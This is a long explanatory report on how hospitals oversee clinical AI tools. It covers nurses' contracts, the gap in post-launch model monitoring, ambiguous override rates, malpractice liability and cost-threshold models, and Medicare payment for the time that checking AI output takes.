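Some nurses have bargained for a formal say in AI. At UC Davis Health in California, the union contract allowed Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers about how it would work on different body types or how quickly nurses had to respond. The hospital went ahead with the sensor on its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beebe found the alerts vague and says nurses noticed the sickest patients getting worse well before the sensor detected it.

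UC Davis dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The hospital could withdraw it fairly easily because it had kept its usual monitors running alongside the sensor. A sepsis model built into the health record is harder to replace, which may help explain why some organisations kept Epic's old version after the new one came out.

In October 2024, nurses at 17 HCA hospitals ratified three-year contracts with AI protections. The union said the contracts ensure that nurses "have a say in the implementation of new technology", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*. By that description, nurses gained a right to be consulted about a tool, but not necessarily a right to refuse its recommendations for a patient. The contracts did not end the dispute over Timpani. In December 2026, the union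 was starting new negotiations at 18 of the 20 HCA facilities where it represents nurses and demanding that HCA stop using the software, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

New York nurses won AI safeguards in a three-year contract after a 41-day strike that began in January 2026. Within months, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses whose job was to show insurers that patients' care was medically necessary. Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* reports the union's claim that software from Datavant replaced them, in breach of the contract. Montefiore called the claims inaccurate and misleading. According to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026), the hospital's spokesperson described Datavant's tools as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, but did not address whether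 they use AI. Disputes like this may depend on definitions, so a union that wants to protect clinical judgment has to make sure the contract covers software that a hospital regards as administrative.

Legislation could protect clinicians who have no union. In July 2026, California lawmakers were considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override automated care recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026). Such a law would help a nurse in Hart's position if her employer disciplined her afterwards. It would help less during the argument, when she has seconds to decide whether to defy the charge nurse. It also wouldn't give anyone the power to pause a faulty tool on a ward.

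### Monitoring as nobody's job

Before a hospital pauses or withdraws a tool, someone has to find out that it is failing. Even an unchanged model can get worse if the hospital's data stop resembling the data it learned from, which can happen when the hospital replaces a laboratory machine, treats a different mix of patients or adopts a new guideline. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts about who looks for this problem. Ten worked in clinical informatics, and the rest were clinicians, computer scientists, and experts in law or ethics.

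Nearly all the interviewees knew that models degrade, but the researchers found no example of a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals. One chief medical informatics officer said that nobody was monitoring anything about five years earlier, so they had started by checking once a year. A computer scientist recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months. The problem was discovered only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

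Interviewees tended to suggest that someone else should do the monitoring. One machine-learning researcher thought it was not a researcher's role and doubted that hospital IT teams, already overwhelmed by old software, could take it on. A legal expert compared leaving it to the physician with sending every player except the goalkeeper off a soccer pitch. Staff turnover also makes monitoring harder. One interviewee had trained junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs and took their knowledge of the models with them.

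Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum". They also argue that hospitals can benefit from "strategic ignorance", because the law does not always hold institutions liable for harms they claim not to have known about. This argument is the least well supported part of the study, because the interviewees mostly described a fear of falling behind competitors, and a busy hospital can neglect monitoring without wanting to stay ignorant.

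The study is small and relies on what people chose to say about their own workplaces, but it helps interpret the national survey in which about half of hospitals with predictive models said they monitored most or all of them. An annual check would presumably count as monitoring in that survey, even though a model could be wrong for months between checks.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. This overstates the evidence, because a study may leave out arrangements that the hospital had. Even if all 12 deployments lacked a mechanism and were typical of others, up to about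 22% of other deployments could have one, at a 95% confidence level.

Hospitals that want to monitor their tools have had little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on the subject, but a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline. Abdelqader and colleagues add that hospitals rarely have funding for monitoring and are even less often required to do it.

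In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The two organisations said detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. A hospital that adopts the guidance has to decide who is responsible for monitoring, but adoption is voluntary, even for the hospitals that most need the guidance.

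US laboratory regulation is stricter. One of Owens's interviewees explained that each hospital laboratory must appoint a director responsible for validating and overseeing its tests, including those the FDA has already approved, and that inspectors visit the laboratories. A similar rule for AI would make one named person responsible for this work, so it would be harder for staff to assume that someone else was doing it.

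That person would still need to persuade the hospital to act. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends setting triggers in advance for retraining, restricting or withdrawing a tool. For example, a hospital might decide to pause a sepsis model on any ward where fewer than 10% of its alerts are correct over a month. The ward's nurses would then not have to argue for the pause. Triggers only work for tools the hospital knows about, though. A report by DiMe, a digital medicine society, and the American Medical Association notes that clinicians and patients often use AI outside formal governance.

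### The same override rate from good and bad checking

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists override rates among the things hospitals should track after launch. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. But an override rate alone doesn't show whether the clinicians were checking well.

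Suppose 13% of a model's alerts are correct, as with Epic's newer model at the University of Michigan. Nurses on one ward judge every alert correctly, so they dismiss 87% of them. Nurses on another ward also dismiss 87%, but at random and without looking at the patient.

| | Ward that judges every alert correctly | Ward that dismisses alerts at random |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts overridden | 870 of 870 | About 757 of 870 |
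| True alerts overridden | 0 of 130 | About 113 of 130 |
| Override rate | 87% | 87% |

The hospital's dashboard would show the same figure for both wards, although the second ward ignored most of its patients with sepsis. Low rates are just as ambiguous. If 1% of an AI's drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer changes 1% of the drafts, but so does a reviewer who picks 1% at random to change.

The hospital can tell the wards apart only by finding out what happened to the patients. On the second ward, about 13% of the overridden alerts concerned patients who did have sepsis. A reviewer who followed up 20 randomly chosen overrides would have a 94% chance of finding at least one of them. The hospital also needs to sample accepted outputs, because errors that clinicians accept don't appear among the overrides. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how one NHS trust in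 the UK studied disagreements between its clinicians and an AI fracture detector while introducing the software, and used what it learned to build a checklist for later projects.

Override rates are more useful as an early warning. If the rate on one ward doubles in a week, something has probably changed in the software, the patients or the staff, and the hospital can start by investigating that ward.

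### Training AI on clinicians' overrides

Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, think hospitals waste overrides by treating them as failures. They propose using overrides as training data, much as developers train language models on people's choices between two answers. The system would record the patient's condition, the AI's recommendation, what the clinician did instead and what happened to the patient later.

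The difficulty is that clinicians override for different reasons, and the proposal distinguishes five:

- **Context:** the clinician knows something that the software doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine.
- **Judgment:** the clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees but has no time to act during this visit.
- **Protocol:** a local rule requires something else.
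- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Only a judgment override should directly change the system's estimate of which treatment is best. Singh and colleagues give the example of a recommended heart failure drug that 35 of 50 primary care doctors decline to start because they are unsure how to manage it. If the system learned from the majority, it would stop recommending a drug that patients need, which they call "suppression bias". Acceptance can mislead too. If a clinician accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking, those acceptances are almost no evidence that the recommendations are right.

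The proposed remedy is to give more weight to overrides from clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area. In simplified form, the chance that a clinician prefers an alternative to the AI's recommendation is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD)), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

Here D is how much better the alternative is than the recommendation, κ is the clinician's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are constants. With invented values of β₀ = 0.2, β₁ = 3 and D = 1, a clinician with κ = 1 would prefer the better alternative 96% of the time, and one with κ = 0 would do so 55% of the time, barely above chance. The system would therefore learn a lot from the first clinician's override and very little from the second's.

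This depends on correctly identifying why each clinician overrode the system. Clinicians don't label their overrides, so the software has to infer the reasons from patterns. It could misclassify a junior nurse's sound objection as a lack of skill and discount it. Hart's refusal would be a context override if the software had no record of the catheter, but the software might give the same refusal almost no weight if it came from a nurse with a low score.

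The value the system learns also depends on how the organisation is paid. Singh and colleagues include payment because they want the AI to work under contracts that reward good outcomes. Under a contract that rewarded something else, the same method could teach it to recommend whatever paid best. They designed the proposal for long-term conditions, where a clinician treats the same patients for months and the results become visible. It is much less suited to a one-off sepsis alert. They have not yet published a test of its predictions.

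### Logs that score the clinician

A system that estimates each clinician's skill also lets managers rank their staff, and Singh and colleagues mention analysis for supervisors as one use. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their employers tracked their behaviour.

Nurses who answer Kaiser's advice lines told CalMatters that managers criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes, and that AI had rated their empathy and tone of voice. One held back from comforting an elderly woman just diagnosed with terminal cancer because she feared a lower performance score. Kaiser says it does not use average call time to assess performance. Even if it doesn't, the nurse's fear affected how she did her job, and a nurse who thinks her manager counts overrides might similarly start accepting alerts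 she doubts.

Performance targets can discourage staff from overriding an algorithm even when overrides are allowed, as a case from outside hospitals shows. In 2023 the news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted, a margin of about five hours for a 20-day stay. Former employees said they risked losing their jobs if they missed the target, while UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide.

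A hospital would create similar pressure if it set a target for the share of AI recommendations that clinicians follow. Kaiser's measure for its rapid-response nurses is safer because it tracks whether they assessed the patient in time, so nurses can disagree with an alert without scoring worse.

Hospitals sometimes need staff names in the log, for instance to investigate an injury or to help a doctor who approves every draft unread. They could limit named records to a patient safety team, give managers only totals for each ward, and agree in the union contract not to use override counts in appraisals. On a ward with two nurses at night, the totals would reveal who had overridden what, so the hospital would have to combine figures from several wards or months.

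## Liability and the decision to override

A clinician with the time and authority to override an AI tool may still hesitate if she thinks a patient could sue her for it. The endocrinologist reviewing the flagged thyroid nodule probably faces more legal risk if she rejects a correct flag than if she accepts a false one. How strongly this difference pushes her towards a biopsy depends on the law, her employer, the developer's contract and what she sees in the nodule.

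### Who a patient can sue

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The patient has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care (the conduct the law expects of a reasonable clinician) and that this caused the harm. Courts usually rely on expert witnesses to say whether the clinician met the standard (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025, *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*). In the United States, state law sets the standard (McNair and Price, 2019, *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*), so two states could treat the same override differently.

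If the endocrinologist overrides the flag and the nodule later proves to be cancer, she isn't liable merely because the AI was right. The court would ask whether a reasonable endocrinologist who saw that ultrasound and that flag would have taken a sample. The answer may change, since the standard of care could come to include the use of AI, as Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out. If most endocrinologists start following the tool, she will find it harder to defend ignoring it. But following it isn't a complete defence. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, which describes how malpractice insurers see AI, warns that doctors could face severe liability if they skip an examination or routine test because the software indicated it was unnecessary.

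The patient may also have a claim against the hospital. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. This claim is harder to make in the US when the doctor is an independent contractor. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it buys a tool without testing it or gives staff no time to check the output.

Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that installs an accurate new system, reduces its doctors to checking the output, and gives them more patients because checking is quick. The doctors end up accepting whatever the system recommends. A patient harmed by a wrong recommendation could sue both the doctor and the clinic, and a court could divide the damages between them. Giorgetti and colleagues worry that the doctor would still bear more than a fair share, becoming a "liability sponge" for faults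 in the software and in the clinic's workflow.

Product liability applies to the developer. Under strict product liability, the patient has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts in England and Wales have held that software isn't a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to Medical Protection, though Phillips notes that the position isn't entirely settled. A UK legal taskforce thinks the Act would cover AI built into a physical product such as a smart fridge, but not most standalone AI. On that view, a patient could have a product claim over AI built into an ultrasound machine but not over the same AI sold separately.

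Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine in US law, the maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A developer that tells doctors about its tool's weaknesses may therefore have a defence against a claim that it failed to warn the patient.

### Contracts that move the bill

The contract between the hospital and the developer can change who finally pays. A limitation of liability caps what the developer owes the hospital. An indemnity clause commits one party, which may be the hospital or the developer, to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

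Suppose a patient wins $2 million from a hospital because of a fault in an AI tool, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fee of $150,000. The hospital or its insurer pays the other $1.85 million. If the patient wins the $2 million from the developer, and the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the full amount. The patient receives the same sum in both cases, but the developer has less reason to fix the fault because others pay most or all of the damages.

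The American Medical Association's October 2026 liability framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). As with disclosure, a large health system is better placed than a small hospital to negotiate these clauses away.

### The endocrinologist's calculation

A simple model shows how these rules could affect an override. It considers only the clinician's self-interest, and uses four quantities:

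- p is the chance that the AI is wrong about this patient.
- A is what the clinician can expect to lose if she accepts a wrong output.
- R is what she can expect to lose if she rejects a right one.
- c is the extra time and paperwork that an override takes.

A and R include the chance that the patient sues and the harm a lawsuit would do to the clinician through lost money and time, distress, and a damaged reputation. Her insurer would pay most of the damages but would not cover all of these losses.

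If she accepts the output, her expected loss is pA. If she overrides it, she pays c for certain and loses R if the AI was right, so her expected loss is (1 − p)R + c. Overriding is the cheaper choice for her only if

p > (c + R) / (A + R)

In this invented example, a claim would cost the endocrinologist $100,000. A needless biopsy leads to a claim in 1 of 500 cases, so A is $200. A delayed cancer diagnosis leads to a claim in 1 of 50 cases, so R is $2,000. Overriding takes half an hour of her time at $200 an hour, so c is $100. The threshold is 2,100 ÷ 2,200, so overriding benefits her financially only if she is more than about 95% sure that the flag is wrong.

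| Situation (all figures invented) | c | A | R | How sure she must be that the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100 | $200 | $2,000 | 95% |
| An override takes an hour | $200 | $200 | $2,000 | No certainty is enough |
| A short form and a quick second opinion | $20 | $200 | $2,000 | 92% |
| A law protects documented overrides | $100 | $200 | $800 | 90% |
| The short form and the law together | $20 | $200 | $800 | 82% |
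| A law protects doctors who accept wrong outputs | $100 | $50 | $2,000 | No certainty is enough |

Staffing mostly affects c. Half an hour is a greater burden when patients are waiting than when a colleague can take over the next appointment. If c is as large as A, she will never have a self-interested reason to override, even if she is certain the AI is wrong, because writing up the disagreement is at least as great a burden to her as the risk from a needless biopsy.

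The law mostly affects A and R. Medical Protection points out that a doctor who rejects an AI output could be accused of negligence if the output turns out to have been appropriate, which raises R. Record-keeping can also affect c. Bizcommunity advises doctors to explain in their notes why they agreed or disagreed with the software. If both choices take the same paperwork, c is zero and the threshold falls to 91%, but doctors would have to write more for every output they accept, which could be most of them.

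### The threshold that would serve the patient

The patient has different things at stake. Suppose a needless biopsy does the patient $500 worth of harm in pain, worry and lost time, and a delay in diagnosing a slow-growing cancer does $2,000 worth. Overriding the flag is then better for the patient if the chance that the flag is wrong exceeds 2,000 ÷ 2,500, or 80%.

In the starting case, the doctor's threshold is 95%. If she is 90% sure that the nodule is a harmless cyst, overriding would be better for the patient, with an expected harm of $200 against $450 for a biopsy. But overriding would cost the doctor $300 on average and accepting the flag only $180, so if she followed her own interest she would order the biopsy.

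The gap between the doctor's threshold and the patient's depends on the disease. If a delay did 21 times as much harm as a needless biopsy, as it might for an aggressive cancer, the patient's threshold would also be about 95%, and the doctor's caution would be right. Liability can be high and still serve patients. The doctor's threshold would match the patient's if overriding took no extra work and R was four times A, whether A was $50 or $5,000. In the starting case R is ten times A, so fear of a lawsuit makes her more cautious about missing cancer than the patient would want.

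Rejecting a good drafted message, by contrast, carries almost no legal risk, because the doctor just writes her own reply. If that takes her five minutes, or about $17 of her time, and sending a harmful error would cost her $500, she is better off rejecting any draft that she thinks has more than about a 3% chance of containing one. But she has to read a draft to become suspicious of it. If one draft in 100 contains such an error and careful reading catches half of them, reading saves her an average of $2.50 per draft, while each minute of her time costs $3.33. If careful reading takes a minute or more, she therefore has a financial incentive to sign without reading, even though she would reject a bad draft if she noticed the error.

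The model assumes she estimates p sensibly. If automation bias makes her too confident in the tool, she will accept wrong outputs even when the law and her employer give her good reasons to override.

### What mock jurors decide

In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI might affect legal risk by asking members of the public to act as jurors. The participants read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI tool had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. For the brain bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when the AI had found it, compared with about half when the AI had missed it. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

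This supports Medical Protection's concern that a doctor who rejects a correct output is in a worse legal position. It also gives doctors a reason to want error rates disclosed, because a radiologist who can tell a jury that half of the tool's flags are false can better explain ignoring one.

The same researchers reported another experiment, with 282 participants, in Nature Health in March 2026. About 75% found that a radiologist who missed an abnormality had breached the standard of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, but only 53% did if the radiologist had read it twice. If the two groups of participants were about the same size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points, so the effect is likely to be real.

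A second reading may therefore protect the doctor as well as the patient. If the endocrinologist's R fell by the same proportion, it would drop from $2,000 to about $1,410, and her threshold would drop from 95% to 94%. That is a small change for the extra time a second reading takes. A radiologist who spends three more minutes on each of 40 scans a day works two more hours, and a hospital that wants this protection has to schedule those hours.

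Unlike the participants in these experiments, real jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers for both sides, get instructions from a judge, and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury because they are settled or end without payment. The experiments also start with a patient who has already sued. They can measure how an override affects the verdict, but A and R also depend on how likely the patient is to sue and how much the insurer would offer to settle.

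### A ruling in Alabama

Actual rulings are more useful, but there are few of them. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case that the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023, over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

That reasoning could help many developers, because such a sentence is easy to write into a licence. It also gives developers a legal reason to insist on a human in the loop, whether or not the human catches any errors. Patients would not normally see the agreement that weakens their claim.

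The Alabama ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, and it concerned one company's contract. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was speaking of AI in general, and many of the systems involved have no doctor between the software and the injured person. The Alabama decision suggests that a doctor's presence could make a large difference to who is liable.

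### Where the law could put the cost

Most countries have not settled who is liable when AI makes an error. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey in which legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to AI adoption in Europe, and only four countries in the region had liability standards for such errors. In the American Medical Association's *AMA* (2026), US physicians ranked clear liability frameworks highest among regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI.

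The main proposals would each help different people.

| Rule | Who pays when a clinician accepts a wrong output | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician stays responsible | The clinician's insurer, and often the employer | Developers |
| The AMA's division | Whoever controlled the part that failed | Doctors |
| Institutional liability | The hospital | Patients and clinicians |
| Strict developer liability | The developer, if the product was defective | Patients, clinicians and hospitals |
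| A shield for developers who disclose | The clinician or hospital | Developers that publish enough |

Leaving responsibility with the clinician makes it clear whom the patient can sue, and the clinician is the only one who has met the patient. In Medical Economics, a panellist at an AMA event said that physicians who use AI are ultimately responsible for outcomes, but also wanted the law to make developers disclose exactly what their tools can and can't do. However, keeping clinicians responsible leaves the endocrinologist's 95% threshold unchanged.

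On October 13, 2026, the AMA released a framework for AI agents that would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The framework isn't binding. For the thyroid tool, it would probably hold the developer accountable for a flaw in the algorithm, the hospital for failing to test it, and the endocrinologist for ignoring something she could see on the screen.

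A separate issue brief later that month assigned distinct responsibilities for clinical AI in general to physicians, developers and health care organisations. The AMA argued that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by the AI when they control little of its development and deployment, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

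In November, the AMA called for legislation based on these ideas. It wants laws protecting physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim reports that it also wants to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, and to require developers to carry liability insurance. Hospitals, insurers and technology companies that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harm its errors cause.

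A doctor who approves an output without reading it might lose the protection, because she has arguably not used the product "as intended". Developers often sell decision support on the understanding that a clinician will review the basis of each recommendation, partly because the FDA's exemption depends on it. A court would have to decide how much review was enough and whether the hospital had allowed time for it. The AMA's rule on compulsory tools is easier to apply, since a doctor can usually prove that her employer required her to use one.

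Institutional liability, which the Lancet Viewpoint favours along with liability for developers, would make the hospital pay for most harm from the AI it uses. Its main attraction is that the hospital also decides how long an override takes, so paying for both needless biopsies and delayed cancers would give it a financial reason to make justified overrides easy. The clinic that Giorgetti and colleagues imagine would have to weigh the cost of missed errors against that of the extra appointments. However, hospitals might respond with stricter protocols that leave clinicians less freedom to disagree with the AI. Small hospitals would also find the insurance hardest to afford, and some might give up useful tools.

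The European Union is moving more of the cost to developers. Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI, as a product subject to strict liability, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult for the patient to prove. Companies that embed AI in medical devices count as manufacturers, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes. A hospital that builds its own sepsis model might also count as a manufacturer.

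The directive bars developers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured patient. This would make it harder to rely on a licence like the one in Alabama. The hospital and developer can still agree on how to split the compensation.

Even under strict liability, the patient must prove that the tool was defective. Suppose the developer of a thyroid tool says that 30% of the tool's flags are false, and tests confirm this. One false flag would not prove a defect, so a patient who had a needless biopsy might still have to show that the doctor was negligent.

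Evidence may also be lost before a patient sues. Cognizant notes that Article 26 of the AI Act will require hospitals to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, once its postponed duties apply. A cancer that the AI missed might not come to light for years. Hospitals should keep the logs for as long as a patient can sue if they want to know what the software displayed at the time, whether to defend a doctor or to claim money back from the developer.

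The RISE Act, which US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors made by AI tools that professionals such as doctors use to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish specified information about their models. The professional would remain responsible for using the tool properly.

This disclosure could restore some of the information hospitals will lose when the federal labels end, but it might also weaken the doctor's legal position. If the published document says that the thyroid tool is unreliable on cysts, a patient's lawyer can ask why she followed the tool. That is a fair question if she had read the document and had time to think about it. If she hadn't read it and had no time to think, the bill would have protected the developer in exchange for a warning that nobody used.

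### Whether protected doctors would check less

Moving liability away from clinicians might make them less careful. In the model, protecting doctors who accept wrong outputs reduces A to $50, which leaves the endocrinologist with no selfish reason to override. The g-AMIE study is only weak evidence for this concern, because its careful reviewers had the full transcript as well as an instruction to act as if they were responsible for the outcome.

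Protecting doctors whether they follow or override the AI, as the AMA proposes, doesn't solve this. If A falls from $200 to $50 and R from $2,000 to $500, R is still ten times A. With c at $100, she still never overrides. Cutting c to $20 as well brings her threshold to about 95%, almost where it began. Her legal risk would be much lower, but the patient would be just as likely to have the needless biopsy.

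A law that protected only overrides would do more for this patient, but it could lead the clinician to override too often. If R fell to $400 and c to $20, she would override whenever she was more than 70% sure, and would reject some flags that the patient would want her to follow. A sensible law would therefore protect overrides only if the clinician had examined the patient and recorded a reason.

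Supporters of shifting liability can reply that doctors care about more than lawsuits. Suppose the endocrinologist counts the patient's harm as if it were her own, adding $500 to A and $2,000 to R. With c at $100, her threshold is 87% under full legal liability and 84% under none, which is closer to the patient's 80%. The threat of a lawsuit therefore makes a conscientious doctor's decision slightly worse, and it improves the decision only for a doctor who would otherwise not check.

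Doctors presumably include both kinds, in unknown proportions. A law could treat them differently by continuing to hold clinicians liable for signing outputs unread when they had time to read them, and making the hospital liable when they lacked the time. The hospital would then need to record how much time it allowed for checking, and patients' lawyers would have a reason to ask for those records.

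## Paying for the time that oversight takes

A hospital has to pay for the time it sets aside for checking AI, and who ultimately bears that cost depends on how the insurer pays. The cost is easiest to trace in Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities, because Medicare publishes its rules and private insurers adopt many of them.

### Ten more minutes under three kinds of payment

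Suppose a nurse costs a hospital $130,000 a year, including benefits, and is away for 15% of her paid hours. Each hour she works then costs about $74, so spending ten more minutes on an alert costs about $12. Ten minutes of a doctor's time, at $200 an hour, costs $33.

For most inpatients, Medicare pays the hospital a fixed sum per admission, set in advance according to the diagnosis and treatment. The sum doesn't rise if the nurse takes ten minutes longer, so the hospital pays the $12 itself. It also keeps the savings if the check prevents a day in intensive care. The hospital therefore has a good reason to pay for checks that prevent expensive complications during the stay, but much less reason to pay for checks that help the patient later.

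Doctors usually bill separately, under the Physician Fee Schedule. As CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) explains, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives each service relative value units (RVUs) for three things and converts them into dollars. Leaving out the adjustment for local costs,

fee = (work RVUs + practice expense RVUs + malpractice RVUs) × conversion factor

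Medicare's 2027 conversion factor is $32.63 per RVU for most clinicians, according to NewsBreak's *Final 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule*. A scan worth one work RVU earns the radiologist about $33 for her own work, separate from practice expense, which covers staff, equipment and supplies. If she reads the scan in ten minutes, she makes $196 an hour. If she spends another ten minutes checking the AI's marks, she makes $98 an hour. She bears that loss if her pay depends on RVUs, and her employer does if she is salaried. Office visits are a partial exception, because a doctor can choose the billing level by total time, and ten more minutes may qualify the visit for a better-paid level.

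Some contracts reward results. In Medicare's Shared Savings Program, groups of doctors and hospitals called accountable care organisations (ACOs) keep part of the savings if their patients cost Medicare less than a benchmark. CMS reports that 75% of the 476 ACOs earned a total of $4.1 billion this way in 2024. One track's share of the savings will rise from 50% to 60% for agreements starting in 2027, according to National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026). At 60%, the ACO recovers the nurse's $12 if the check saves Medicare $20. But a shorter stay in intensive care doesn't usually save Medicare anything, because Medicare pays a fixed sum for the admission. The ACO gains only if the check also prevents care that Medicare would have paid for separately, such as a readmission or a stay in a nursing home.

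### The price of a round-the-clock post

A round-the-clock post takes about 4.9 full-time nurses, so at $130,000 each it costs about $637,000 a year.

A hospital that judged its programme by cost per alert would prefer the least precise model, because the cost of the post would be spread over more alerts. With the 51 alerts a day estimated for Epic's newer sepsis model at the University of Michigan, each alert costs $34. A more precise model that found the same patients with 26 alerts a day would raise the cost to $67 per alert, and a less precise one that needed 95 would lower it to $18. The cost per patient correctly flagged is about $263 in all three cases, because the cost of the post and the number of sepsis patients found stay the same.

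Each Kaiser hospital gets only about 760 alerts a year, so the same post would cost more than $800 per alert there, although Kaiser's nurses also spend much of their time on other high-risk patients. Cost per admission is a better guide to whether a hospital can afford the post. *Medicare finalizes 2.3% hospital inpatient pay raise for 2027* (Halleman, 2026) reports that hospitals called the increase inadequate. On a hypothetical average payment of $15,000, the increase would be $345 per patient. The last column below assumes that other insurers raise their payments by the same amount.

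| Admissions per year | Cost of the post per admission | Share of the $345 increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $637 | 185% |
| 8,000 (about the size of a Kaiser hospital) | $80 | 23% |
| 30,000 | $21 | 6% |

One post would cost the smallest hospital nearly twice its annual increase, before it paid for other rising costs. Medicare pays many small rural hospitals based on their costs instead of a fixed sum, so it would cover part of the post's cost there.

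The post could still be very good value. If each of Kaiser's 760 alerts concerned a different patient, the lower risk of death in Escobar's study would mean about 25 fewer deaths within 30 days at each hospital every year, at roughly $26,000 per death avoided. That figure leaves out the cost of the remote nurses and the software, and the study was observational. But even if the true benefit were a fifth as large, most health systems would consider $130,000 per death avoided reasonable. However, the hospital pays for the nurses and gets no extra payment when a patient survives.

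### Where AI has a payment of its own

CMS acknowledges that Medicare's payment systems were not built for AI. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that clinicians' work determines most payment under the fee schedule, but AI is often valuable because it reduces that work. Medicare would therefore pay very little for an AI that needed no clinician.

The AMA, which maintains the billing codes, sorts AI services into three classes. Roughly, assistive software flags something, augmentative software adds an analysis for the clinician to interpret, and autonomous software produces a conclusion on its own. From 2027, the classes will depend on the software's output and clinical role instead of the "work performed by the machine". Classifying a service doesn't guarantee payment for the software or the clinician, because Medicare still has to decide whether and how to pay for each coded service.

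The best-known autonomous code, 92229, covers software that examines photographs of the retina for disease. For 2021, an AMA committee recommended counting a $25 fee for each AI analysis as a direct cost. CMS refused and left its regional contractors to set the price. A year later, CMS set national values by matching the code to an existing service. The agency pays for the software as a practice expense, and Wilson Sonsini describes such payments as generally low. CMS pays nothing for a clinician's review because the service doesn't include one.

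For inpatients, Medicare sometimes pays a temporary add-on for new technology on top of the fixed sum. In August 2026 the company Aidoc announced that CMS had approved one for its software that looks for urgent findings on CT scans of the body, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). The add-on helps the hospital pay for software that sorts the radiologist's list, but it doesn't pay the radiologist for dealing with false flags, or anyone for checking on the patients whose scans have moved down the list.

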